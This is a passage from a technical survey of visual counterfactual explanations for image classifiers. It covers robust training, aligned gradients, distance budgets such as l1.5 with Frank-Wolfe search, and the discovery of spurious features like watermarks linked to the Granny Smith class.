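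Pictures altered using the robust classifier took on features of the target class, while an ordinary network with the same budget gave grainy versions of the originals. With the noise level σ at 1.0, PGD tended to produce a single coherent object, and at 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the picture. Even at 0.5, the pictures often lacked overall structure, and one solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes. The researchers judged all of this by eye. They also tried an adversarially trained base network and saw no large difference in quality.

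Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If the smoothed classifier gives its top class a probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, its answer stays the same for every change up to a length of:

r = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed length is about 0.64. A change of that length, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each color value by less than half a brightness level. The guarantee rules out the smallest adversarial examples, but it cannot explain why a change of length 40 looks like the target class.

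### Whether gradients mark the features that a classifier uses

A gradient can look meaningful without showing what a classifier relies on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most informative. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two datasets. One kept only a top share of the pixels, such as the top 10%, and the other kept only the same share from the bottom. They blanked out the rest, trained a new network on each dataset and compared the networks' accuracy. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the top pixels should be more accurate.

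For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest whenever each group made up less than 40% of the image. For robust networks, the largest-gradient pixels were more informative, and the gap grew with the perturbation budget used in training. The largest-gradient pixels were also more informative for a small ordinary network trained on photographs of house numbers.

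Real photographs do not come with a list of the pixels that a network uses, so the researchers also built a dataset in which the relevant part of each image is known. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines unrelated to the label. Both ordinary and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. The gradients of the robust networks highlighted only the digit, while those of the ordinary networks also highlighted the pattern.

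The researchers suspected that the gradient was marking places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. When they always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that feature leakage can occur in a simplified setting. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large in every block where the signal might appear, and zero in blocks where it never does.

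This complicates the idea that noise in an ordinary counterfactual shows hidden features the network used. An ordinary network may be sensitive to a faint trace of a digit in the wrong block, even though nothing in that block influenced its answer. Such a trace could legitimately appear in a counterfactual, which is supposed to show what would change the answer, but it would be misleading as an explanation of the original answer. The test also checks only where gradients are large, not whether following them produces something that looks like the target class.

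### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robustness leads to aligned gradients, the reverse might also be true. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any adversarial examples. They added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · Σₖ ( 1 − cos( ∇ₓfₖ(x), g(x, k) ) )

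For every class k, the second term penalises the angle between the network's input gradient ∇ₓfₖ(x) and a chosen direction g(x, k), which is meant to make the image look more like that class. The correct direction is unknown, so several were tried. The simplest points from the current image towards an arbitrary image of class k. Others point towards the average image of the class or the nearest image in it. The most sophisticated uses a diffusion model, which can estimate the direction that makes an image more realistic in general and the direction that makes it more realistic as a member of class k. Subtracting the first from the second gives the direction that makes the label k more probable.

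The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack has a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% |
| Gradients towards the nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% |
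| Adversarial training (Euclidean) | 86.8% | 60.8% |

Every version made the network far more robust, and raising λ made it more robust still and, judged by eye, better aligned. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version reached 66.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.0% for adversarial training. Ganz and colleagues conclude that alignment and robustness each promote the other.

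In the second row of the table, a direction towards one arbitrary picture of a frog gave most of the benefit, even though it is a poor description of what makes an image look like a frog. Much of the robustness may therefore come from forcing the gradients into any simple, consistent pattern, and less from their resemblance to what people see. On this dataset, the method also reduced clean accuracy more than adversarial training did.

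Ordinary training places little restriction on a classifier's input gradients, because the loss depends on the output for each training photograph and not on how that output would change if the pixels changed. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) repeats a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can change these gradients arbitrarily without affecting the classifier's loss or accuracy. Adversarial training also penalises errors at points around each photograph, which restricts the gradients.

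The same paper gives some evidence that robust gradients are more informative, not just better looking. The researchers used a classifier's gradients to steer an ImageNet diffusion model towards a requested class. Replacing an ordinary classifier with a robust one improved the FID from 2.97 to 2.85, and people preferred the pictures made with the robust one. Without any classifier the FID was 5.91, so making the classifier robust improved the score much less than adding a classifier did.

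### Directions in which real images do not vary

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Realistic images form a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and this part is called the data manifold. Some small changes to a photograph, such as making an ear slightly longer, produce another realistic image. Most produce an image off the manifold that no camera would record, such as the same photograph with a layer of static.

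An input gradient can be split into a part along the manifold and a part pointing off it. If a very small random change u has the same variance σ² in every direction, the classifier's output changes by about ∇f · u. The average squared change is then σ²‖∇f‖² for the whole of u and σ²‖∇f_off‖² for its off-manifold part. Dividing the second by the first gives:

relative sensitivity off the manifold = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

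If a classifier hardly reacts to changes that take a photograph off the manifold of realistic images, its gradient must lie almost entirely along that manifold. Following the gradient for a short distance therefore produces another realistic photograph. The proof covers only tiny changes, and extending it to larger ones requires the manifold to be fairly flat.

Adversarial training and similar methods do not distinguish between directions along the image manifold and directions off it, so it isn't obvious why they should reduce sensitivity to one more than the other. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold, because that is where cats differ from dogs. Penalising that sensitivity raises the classification loss. Sensitivity off the manifold does not improve accuracy on real photographs, so training can remove it without raising the loss.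 They present this as an argument rather than a proof.

They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks trained by several methods and to different degrees of robustness. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, gave an estimate of the directions along the manifold. As a measure of alignment, they compared each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would make the image more probable for its class. The results fell into three regimes:

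- Weakly robust networks were accurate, but reacted more to random changes off the manifold than along it. Their gradients looked like noise.
- Moderately robust networks reacted much less to changes off the manifold, and about as much as before to changes along it. Their gradients were the best aligned.
- Excessively robust networks also stopped reacting to changes along the manifold. Their accuracy fell steeply and their gradients became less aligned again.

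Training for more robustness should improve visual counterfactuals only up to a point. One weakness in the evidence is that it measures similarity with features from AlexNet, an ordinary network, so the evaluation of one classifier again depends partly on another.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero in any part of the image, such as a background, that is independent of the label. In a test with the letter A added to handwritten digits as a distraction, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was smaller for an ordinary network. However, alignment does not protect against spurious features. If cheetahs usually stand in yellow grass in the training data, the grass is not independent of the label. Even the best possible classifier for that data may use the grass, which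 can then appear in a perfectly aligned gradient.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compares networks whose training ranges from modelling whole images to only telling classes apart. It tests them against human behaviour, including judgements of which distorted image patch looks closest to an original, and reports that networks between the two extremes match people best. This fits the idea that a classifier needs to learn some, but not all, of what makes images look realistic.

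### Where the explanations compete

In all these accounts, an ordinary classifier responds to something that a robust one ignores. The accounts differ on what that is, and therefore on what the noise in an ordinary classifier's counterfactual means. According to Ilyas and colleagues, much of the noise consists of real patterns that help to predict the label. In the geometric account, it mostly reflects the classifier's sensitivity to changes that never occur in real photographs, and it would not help a user understand how frogs differ from trucks.

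The mislabelled training set is evidence for the first view. A network that learned from imperceptible changes could classify unaltered photographs, so at least some of those changes must lie in directions in which real photographs vary. Adversarial examples that are themselves realistic images are another problem for the geometric account. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) cite several studies that found such examples, and argue that keeping the search on the data manifold is not enough to produce a meaningful counterfactual. They instead measure distance with the features of a robust network. If they are right, robust networks do more than keep images realistic.

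A third account places the cause inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share directions, which is called superposition, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is small on normal images, but an attacker can combine small amounts of many features so that their interference adds up to a strong false signal for "truck". The change looks like noise because it is a mixture of features that have nothing to do with trucks.

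They tested this with small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how rarely each feature occurred. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, except in one case, where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect sign for ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few features at a time, on ResNet-18 networks with different training budgets. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition, but the result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because a network that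 has dropped its non-robust features has fewer features to store.

The mislabelled training set does not distinguish between these two explanations either. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the imperceptible changes work as training material because they activate overlapping combinations of useful features. A network could then learn from the changes even if the data contained no special class of invisible patterns.

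The difference matters when using a robust classifier's counterfactuals to understand an ordinary one. If the ordinary classifier relies on invisible patterns in the data, the robust classifier's pictures leave out part of what drives its decisions. If the problem is mainly interference, the two classifiers could rely on much the same visible features, and the pictures would be a better guide. Removing superposition from an ordinary network would help test the two accounts. The network should become robust if interference is the main cause, and stay vulnerable if it can still learn non-robust features from its training data. Gorton and Lewis could run such a test only on their small networks, because they had no way to control superposition in a real one.

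## How far the image may change and how distance is measured

The picture that a search produces depends on the classifier, and also on how far a person lets the image move from the original and how they measure that distance. Researchers at the University of Tübingen examined both choices in the 2020 paper by Augustin and colleagues and the 2022 paper by Boreiko and colleagues.

### The most confident image within a budget

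Augustin and colleagues introduce counterfactual explanations in the usual way, as the smallest change that moves the decision to the target class. But the definition they work with is different:

maximise over z:  p(k | z),  subject to ‖z − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε and every value of z between 0 and 1

Here p(k | z) is the classifier's confidence that image z belongs to the target class k, and ‖z − x₀‖₂ is the Euclidean (l2) distance from the original. The search looks for the image with the highest confidence within the budget, which is generally not the nearest image that the classifier assigns to k.

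In one example from Augustin and colleagues, a classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, labelled a flower "rose" with 86% confidence. Changing the image within a budget of 0.5 raised the confidence in "tulip" only to 2%. It reached 52% with a budget of 1.0, 96% with 1.5 and 100% with 2.5. The label therefore changes somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0, so the last picture in the series, with a budget of 3.0, is at least three times as far from the original as it needs to be to change the label.

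The budget is more practical than the weight λ in the original formula because it sets how much the image may change. Boreiko and colleagues point out that λ has no direct interpretation. An image that only just crosses the boundary can also be hard to read, because the classifier is still split between two classes. However, the most confident image within the budget may not deserve to be called a counterfactual.

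The maximisation is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, so the search is not guaranteed to find the best image. Augustin and colleagues used 500 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

### Robust classifiers and unfamiliar images

A search for high confidence is informative only if confidence rises because features of the target class have appeared. Adversarial training encourages this near the training photographs, but its loss covers only images whose distance from a training photograph is within the training budget. A classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles may still be very confident about a painting or a plate of food, because nothing in its training lowered its confidence on such images.

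Augustin and colleagues added a second term to adversarial training to correct this. They call the method RATIO, for "Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution":

minimise over θ:  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₁ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ · E_u [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ of L(θ, u + δ, uniform) ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. In the second, u is an unfamiliar image, for which the classifier should give every class the same probability, or 10% each on CIFAR-10. The inner search changes u to move the predicted probabilities as far as possible from equal, and the training step then moves them back toward equal. For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures, and ε₂ was 1.0.

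The table compares the resulting classifiers. The attack on test photographs may change each one by up to 0.5. The last column gives the probability that a classifier is more confident about a random test photograph than about a random unfamiliar image that an attacker has changed by up to 1.0 to raise the classifier's confidence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average confidence on unfamiliar images | Familiar image ranked higher, under attack |
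|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 57.4% |
| RATIO, ε₁ = 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% | 84.3% |
| RATIO, ε₁ = 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 31.9% | 83.6% |

Adversarial training alone hardly reduced confidence on unfamiliar images, while RATIO nearly halved it. RATIO with the smaller budget was also as robust to attacks as adversarial training with the larger budget, and its clean accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher. The researchers suggest that the second term trains the classifier to ignore irrelevant features, which also helps on familiar photographs.

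The difference is clear when the starting image is unfamiliar. In one example from Augustin and colleagues, the classifier with adversarial training alone assigned "truck" a confidence of 26% at first, 84% with a budget of 0.5 and 99% with 1.0, although strong truck features had not yet appeared. The RATIO classifier's top label for the same image was "cat", and its confidence rose more slowly, from 13% to 34% with a budget of 1.0 and 97% with 2.0.

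RATIO made much less difference to the pictures when the search started from a familiar photograph. On CIFAR-10, its pictures looked very similar to those from adversarial training with a budget of 0.5, and on Restricted ImageNet the quality was about equal, but it improved the pictures of house numbers. Its main benefit is therefore that high confidence becomes a better sign that the features are there.

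Even this sign can mislead. Augustin and colleagues show changes between "car" and "truck" that raise the confidence from 0 to 1 but tell a viewer little. Pictures of people in CIFAR-100 often came out distorted, perhaps because the unfamiliar training images included many people and the classifier had been trained with RATIO to give those images no particular label.

On the larger photographs of Restricted ImageNet, the new features often appeared half-transparent over the original object, and sometimes several dog heads appeared instead of one. The researchers attributed this partly to the l2 distance, which favours many small changes over a few large ones, and suggested replacing it with a more localised measure.

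### What a budget means for each pixel

Dividing an l2 budget by the square root of the number of colour values gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average in which large changes count for more. Boreiko and colleagues use an l2 budget of 12 for ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 colour values. That is 0.031 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

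The same budget allows a much larger change per value in a small image. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so a budget of 12 allows a root-mean-square change of about 55 levels. Augustin and colleagues multiplied their training budgets by seven when they moved from CIFAR-10 to Restricted ImageNet. Because the larger images have 49 times as many values, this keeps the average change per value the same.

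The average does not determine where the changes go. An l2 budget of 12 allows every value to shift by 8 levels, but it also allows 144 values to go from one end of the brightness range to the other while the rest stay the same. Other distances set a different exchange rate between these two extremes. The general formula is:

l_p distance = ( Σ |change in value i|ᵖ )^(1/p)

This is the Euclidean distance when p = 2 and the sum of the sizes of all the changes when p = 1. Doubling the change to one value multiplies the amount it adds to the sum inside the brackets by 2 under l1, 2.8 under l1.5 and 4 under l2. Large changes to single values therefore count for more, relative to small changes, under l2 than under l1.

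The next table works this out for the budgets that Boreiko and colleagues use on ImageNet.

| Distance | Budget | Change per value if spread evenly | Values that could cross the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 400 | 0.7 levels | 400 |
| l1.5 | 50 | 4.5 levels | about 354 |
| l2 | 12 | 7.9 levels | 144 |

The l1.5 images were an average l2 distance of 11.0 from the originals, close to the l2 budget of 12. The l1.5 and l2 images therefore differ mainly in where the changes lie, rather than in how far they are from the originals.

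### Why l2 alters the background and l1 leaves specks

The input gradient shows how the exchange rate affects a picture. Suppose that the score rises by wᵢ for each unit of change in value i, and that these rates stay constant. For p above 1, and leaving aside the limits at 0 and 1, the best use of an l_p budget changes each value in proportion to:

|wᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

Under l2 the exponent is 1, so a value with a tenth of another's gradient gets a tenth of its change. Under l1.5 the exponent is 2, so it gets a hundredth. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and almost all of the change goes to the values with the largest gradients.

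Suppose an animal covers 10,000 colour values, the background covers 100,000, and the gradient is ten times as large on the animal. Under l2, half of the total change goes to the background, because its many small changes add up. Under l1.5, the background gets only 9%. Under l1, it gets nothing as long as any value on the animal can still change in the direction of the gradient.

The l1 distance has the opposite problem of concentrating the change in a few values. The search pushes the value with the largest gradient until it reaches 0 or 1, then moves to the next. If the red value of a pixel goes to its maximum while green and blue stay low, a bright red dot appears. When Boreiko and colleagues changed a picture of a dung beetle that the classifier had labelled "tiger beetle", l1 produced specks in unnatural colours and l2 altered the background. With l1.5, most of the change was on the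 beetle. The classifier's confidence in "dung beetle" after the change was 88% with l1, 99% with l1.5 and 100% with l2.

Boreiko and colleagues also measured where the changes fell in 2,048 ImageNet photographs in which others had outlined the object. Only 57% of the l2 change fell on the object. The researchers then measured the overlap between the object and the smallest group of pixels containing 95% of each change, with 1 being a perfect match. The overlap was 0.05 for l1, 0.38 for l1.5 and 0.35 for l2. The l1 changes were too sparse to cover much of the object. The changes need not match the object perfectly, since turning one animal into another may require larger ears or a longer tail outside the original outline.

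The choice of 1.5 is a compromise. Boreiko and colleagues compared only 1, 1.5 and 2, so their results don't show that 1.5 is better than, say, 1.3 or 1.7.

The distance also affects which features of a class a viewer sees. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis used the same robust classifier to turn random noise into mushrooms under two kinds of budget. A sparse version of l1 produced whole mushrooms with caps and stems, while l2 produced mostly the texture of gills, with diffuse colours. A viewer who saw only the l2 image might conclude that the classifier recognises mushrooms by their texture and has learned nothing about their shape.

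### The Frank-Wolfe search

The projection that PGD relies on is simple for l2, and an efficient method exists for l1, but Boreiko and colleagues had none for l1.5. They used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm instead, which needs no projection because it always stays within the budget. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis had already used this algorithm to make sparse changes. With a plain l1 budget, it alters at most one pixel per step, which is too slow for large photographs, so Roberts and Tsiligkaridis changed a chosen share of the pixels at each step, picking those with the largest gradients.

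The version by Boreiko and colleagues, called Auto-Frank-Wolfe, works as follows for l1.5:

1. Compute the input gradient w of the logarithm of the target confidence at the current image xₜ.
2. Treat the gradient as constant and find the image s with the highest score inside the budget. Its values are sᵢ = x₀ᵢ + sign(wᵢ) · min( rᵢ, (|wᵢ| / 1.5μ)² ). Here rᵢ is how far value i can move from the original before it reaches 0 or 1. The number μ is the same for all values and makes the total change fit the budget.
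3. Move part of the way towards s, using xₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ) · xₜ + γ · s.
4. Reduce the fraction γ as the search goes on, according to γ = M / (2 + √t). M starts at 2, and the program cuts it by a quarter whenever checks borrowed from Auto-PGD show too little progress.
5. Stop after 75 steps. Repeat the search from five random starts and keep the image with the highest target confidence.

The third step always stays within the l1.5 budget, because any blend of two images within that budget is also within it. If M stays at 2, the search moves halfway towards s at t = 4 and a fifth of the way at t = 64.

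Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks ignored the limits at 0 and 1 in the second step and cut off any excess afterwards, which wastes part of the allowed change. Boreiko and colleagues proved that the formula above handles both limits at once, and that sorting the values is a quick way to find μ. This gave a small but consistent improvement.

With 75 steps, the method reached a higher average target confidence than any of the fixed schedules tested. With an l2 budget, where Auto-PGD is also available, the two methods reached nearly the same final confidences on 10,000 images. The choice of algorithm is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between l1.5 and l2 images.

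### Image scores and a study with 18 people

FID is awkward here because unchanged photographs would get an excellent score. Boreiko and colleagues therefore averaged two scores. For the first, they changed 10,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs towards their second most likely class. For the second, they started from unfamiliar or unusually difficult images, which must change substantially to resemble typical ImageNet photographs.

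The two classifiers were the MIT group's robust ResNet-50, trained with an l2 budget of 3, and the same network after three more passes through the training data to make it withstand changes measured with several distances. The table gives the average FID, where lower is better.

| Classifier | l1 | l1.5 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 27.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| After training on several distances | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

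The l1 images were clearly the worst. The gap between l1.5 and l2 is small, and l2 scored better on the original robust network, so the FID results alone are weak evidence for l1.5. Boreiko and colleagues warn that such scores need "great care". On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier scored 12.2 on familiar photographs, about as well as two robust ones, only because tiny changes made it fully confident.

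A more direct test used 18 volunteers, all machine learning researchers who did not work on visual counterfactuals and had not seen the images before. For each of 94 photographs, they saw the l1, l1.5 and l2 versions and marked which were realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle but understandable changes. They could mark several versions or none.

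| Judgement | l1 | l1.5 | l2 | p-value, l1.5 against l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% | 0.02 |
| Meaningful | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 0.6 |
| Subtle | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% | 0.000053 |

The participants found l1.5 images subtler than l2 images and somewhat more realistic, but no more meaningful. Differences of four to eight percentage points can give such small p-values only if the test counts every answer as a separate observation. Answers from the same person or about the same photograph tend to be related, so the evidence on realism is probably weaker than the p-value of 0.02 implies. The result for subtlety is more convincing. Participants judged even the l1.5 images realistic well under half the time.

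### How much robust training is needed

Boreiko and colleagues also varied the training budget to see how robust a classifier has to be. They trained five networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and made pictures from each.

| Training budget (l2) | Clean accuracy | Average FID, l1.5 pictures | Average FID, l2 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.6% | 31.6 | 34.3 |
| 0.25 | 90.8% | 29.9 | 31.4 |
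| 0.5 | 88.8% | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| 0.75 | 84.8% | 32.2 | 32.3 |
| 1.0 | 80.6% | 32.1 | 31.9 |

The researchers judged a training budget of 0.1 too small, saw little difference between 0.25 and 0.75, and found more artefacts at 1.0. The scores differ only slightly but are best at 0.25, where accuracy is almost as high as at 0.1. This agrees with Srinivas and colleagues' finding that moderately robust networks have the best-aligned gradients. It also means that readable pictures do not require the largest loss of accuracy.

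The kind of robustness mattered more on ImageNet. For l1.5 counterfactuals, the average FID was 29.8 with an ordinary ResNet-50, 23.8 with an l∞-trained one, and 16.4 with an l2-trained one. One extra pass of training on several distances improved the l∞-trained network's FID from 23.8 to 15.1 but reduced its clean accuracy from 62.4% to 57.6%. Someone whose robust classifier was trained for an unsuitable distance may therefore not need to train a new one from scratch.

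Accuracy under attack is by itself a poor guide to the quality of a classifier's counterfactual images. A CIFAR-10 network trained to give stable answers under random noise classified 71.4% of photographs correctly under an l2 attack with a budget of 0.5, but its counterfactuals showed few features of the target class. The RATIO classifier was slightly less robust than the best network in the comparison (79.9% against 81.7%), but its l2 counterfactuals had a much better average FID (19.1 against 34.9). Part of that lead may be due to the test, which took its unfamiliar images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection RATIO also uses in training.

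### One photograph at several budgets

The effect of the budget is clearest in pictures made from the same photograph. Boreiko and colleagues started with a photograph of a coral reef that their classifier had labelled "Gila monster", a kind of lizard, with only 12% confidence. They changed it towards two other classes using three l1.5 budgets.

| Target class | Budget 50 | Budget 75 | Budget 100 |
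|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| Volcano | 91% | 100% | 100% |

At a budget of 50, the changes are sparse and subtle, and become more pronounced as the budget grows. Doubling the budget from 50 to 100 allows about 2.8 times as many colour values to cross the full range, 1,000 instead of 354. For "volcano", the confidence had already reached 100% at 75, so it can't be used to measure how much more the picture changed between 75 and 100.

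Some changes are out of reach even with a budget of 100. Boreiko and colleagues tried to turn a soccer ball into a tennis ball, but most of the ball's pixels were either black or white. Making a white pixel pure yellow means moving its blue value across the full range, and making a black pixel pure yellow means doing so for both red and green. A budget of 100 could turn at most 1,000 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels pure yellow, or about 2%. The classifier's confidence that the image showed a tennis ball stayed below 80%, whereas successful pictures usually reach at least 97%.

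This failure reflects the budget more than what the classifier has learned about tennis balls, so someone who saw only the failed picture could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis also found that a diving cage appeared around white sharks under l2 but not under their sparse budget, so a single picture can also fail to show a spurious feature.

No single budget suits every image. Boreiko and colleagues recommend letting users vary the budget and watch the image change. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* automates the choice by taking the smallest l1.5 budget out of 50, 75, 100 and 150 that gives more than 90% confidence. It reports that this often required a large budget and often produced unrealistic-looking images. The 20 participants in its study judged 24.6% of the l1.5 images realistic, compared with 38.2% in the earlier study, but the two studies used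 different procedures, so these figures are not directly comparable.

A series is also easier to interpret than the most confident picture alone. For the flower labelled "rose", the picture with a budget of 1.0 shows a change sufficient for the classifier to prefer "tulip", and the picture with a budget of 3.0 shows one that makes it almost certain. Each budget has its own search, so the larger change does not necessarily contain the smaller one. Someone who receives only the final picture therefore needs to know the budget, the distance and the confidence, and even then cannot tell which changes were needed to change the label.

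## Watermarks on apples and cages in shark photographs

An altered picture explains one decision about one photograph. If the same odd pattern appears whenever different photographs are altered towards the same class, it may reflect something the classifier has learned about the class as a whole. Boreiko and colleagues found three such patterns in a robust ResNet-50, the one trained to withstand changes measured with several distances. They tested only one experimentally, and that case is the best evidence that the method can uncover a spurious feature nobody was looking for.

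### Text on Granny Smith apples

When Boreiko and colleagues made pictures for the class "Granny Smith", a green apple, they noticed that marks that looked like text appeared consistently, whatever the starting photograph. In one example, the classifier labelled the original photograph "bell pepper" with 95% confidence. After a change within an l1.5 budget of 50, the picture contained text-like marks, and the classifier labelled it "Granny Smith" with 94% confidence.

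Almost none of the Granny Smith training photographs contain text as part of the scene, so the researchers suspected watermarks, the faint words that photo agencies print across sample pictures. They checked the roughly 1,300 photographs by hand and found watermarks on 90 of them, including 53 from the agency iStockphoto. Other classes also contain watermarked photographs, but only this one seemed to have so many with the same watermark.

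To test the idea, they pasted an imitation iStockphoto watermark onto the test photographs and ran three classifiers on them. The third, Noisy Student, is a more accurate network that was also trained on JFT-300M, Google's private image collection. In the table, precision is the share of photographs labelled "Granny Smith" that show one, and recall is the share of Granny Smith photographs that get the label.

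| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Granny Smith precision | Granny Smith recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| Noisy Student | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

The drops in precision are large, but they come from few photographs. The percentages fit a test set with 30 photographs of Granny Smiths and 29,970 of other things. If that is right, the number of photographs wrongly labelled "Granny Smith" rose from 14 to 27 for the robust network, from 3 to 22 for the ordinary one and from 3 to 13 for Noisy Student. The watermark very rarely changed a label to "Granny Smith", so the bell pepper is an unusual case. The robust network labelled it "Granny Smith" with 65% confidence once the watermark was added.

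The watermark also reduced accuracy across all classes. Boreiko and colleagues attribute this to its lines, which resemble features of bows, safety pins and reels. Some of the new Granny Smith errors could therefore come from this general drop in accuracy. But if the robust network's roughly 2,100 additional errors were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, there would be about two per class, and 13 of them were "Granny Smith". For the ordinary network, an even spread would give about four per class, and there were 19 for "Granny Smith". For Noisy Student, it would give less than one, and there were 10. Testing a different watermark or unrelated text would have provided a better comparison, but the researchers do not report such a test.

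### Why the pasted watermark is stronger evidence than the altered picture

The search that produces an altered picture changes thousands of pixel values at once, in whatever way raises the score. The text-like marks are only some of these changes, and a greener colour or a rounder outline might account for most of the increase. A viewer who sees letters in a blur might also be mistaken. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the suitably cautious claim that an altered feature with no causal link to the label "might indicate" that the classifier has learned a shortcut.

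The pasting test changes one thing, which the researchers chose before they knew the result. If precision had stayed the same, the hypothesis would have failed. The test also used real photographs, and two of its three classifiers were not used to make the altered pictures.

Even so, the test does not prove that the 53 training photographs caused the problem. Proving that would require retraining the network without them and repeating the test. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that JFT-300M must contain similar watermarks, because Noisy Student is affected despite its much larger training set. But Noisy Student was also trained on ImageNet, so the same 53 photographs could be responsible.

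The hypothesis came from the altered pictures. Without them, nobody would have had a reason to count watermarks in this class rather than in the other 999. But a person still had to notice the marks and recognise them as text. The researchers leave automating this step to future work, and do not say how many of their Granny Smith pictures they inspected or what share contained the marks.

### Cages, fingers and blue sky

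The second pattern appeared in pictures of sharks. Boreiko and colleagues started with a photograph of a coral reef. When they changed it to raise the classifier's confidence in "tiger shark", a shark appeared from the left, but when they did the same for "white shark", only a grid appeared. Grids were very common in pictures for "white shark" but did not appear for "tiger shark" or "hammerhead".

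Many of the white shark pictures in the training data show parts of the cage that protects the diver taking the photograph, which may explain the bars. Drawing bars was apparently an easier way to raise this classifier's score than drawing a shark.

The comparison between sharks makes it unlikely that the grids come from the underwater setting or from the search itself. However, the researchers did not count the cages or paste one onto test photographs. If they are right, the classifier should often label a photograph of an empty underwater cage "white shark", which would be easy to check.

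The coral reef example also shows an advantage of counterfactuals over heatmaps, which mark the parts of a given photograph that mattered for a decision. A heatmap can reveal the cage only in a photograph that contains one. The counterfactual search produced the grid from a photograph with neither a cage nor a shark.

The third pattern involves the tench, a freshwater fish. Anglers often hold one up to the camera, so many training photographs contain hands and faces. Some pictures altered towards the "tench" class gained human fingers or even a face. Researchers already knew about this correlation, so the example serves as a check that the method can find known correlations.

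All three patterns were visible with the l1.5 and l2 distances, but not with l1.

Santurkar and colleagues had a similar problem in 2019 with the horse and zebra classifier whose translations failed. It seems to have linked "horse" with blue sky, so turning a zebra into a horse changed the background instead of the animal. They had trained this classifier with a limit on the change to each pixel. Translations with another classifier, which they trained on the same photographs with an l2 limit, changed the stripes as intended. A correlation in the data therefore does not determine what a classifier will learn.

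### Searching for the causes of mistakes

People found these four cases by looking at pictures and noticing something strange. To search more systematically, researchers examined the individual features inside a robust network. The MIT group had already shown that changing a photograph to strengthen one of these features brings out a pattern that people can often recognise.

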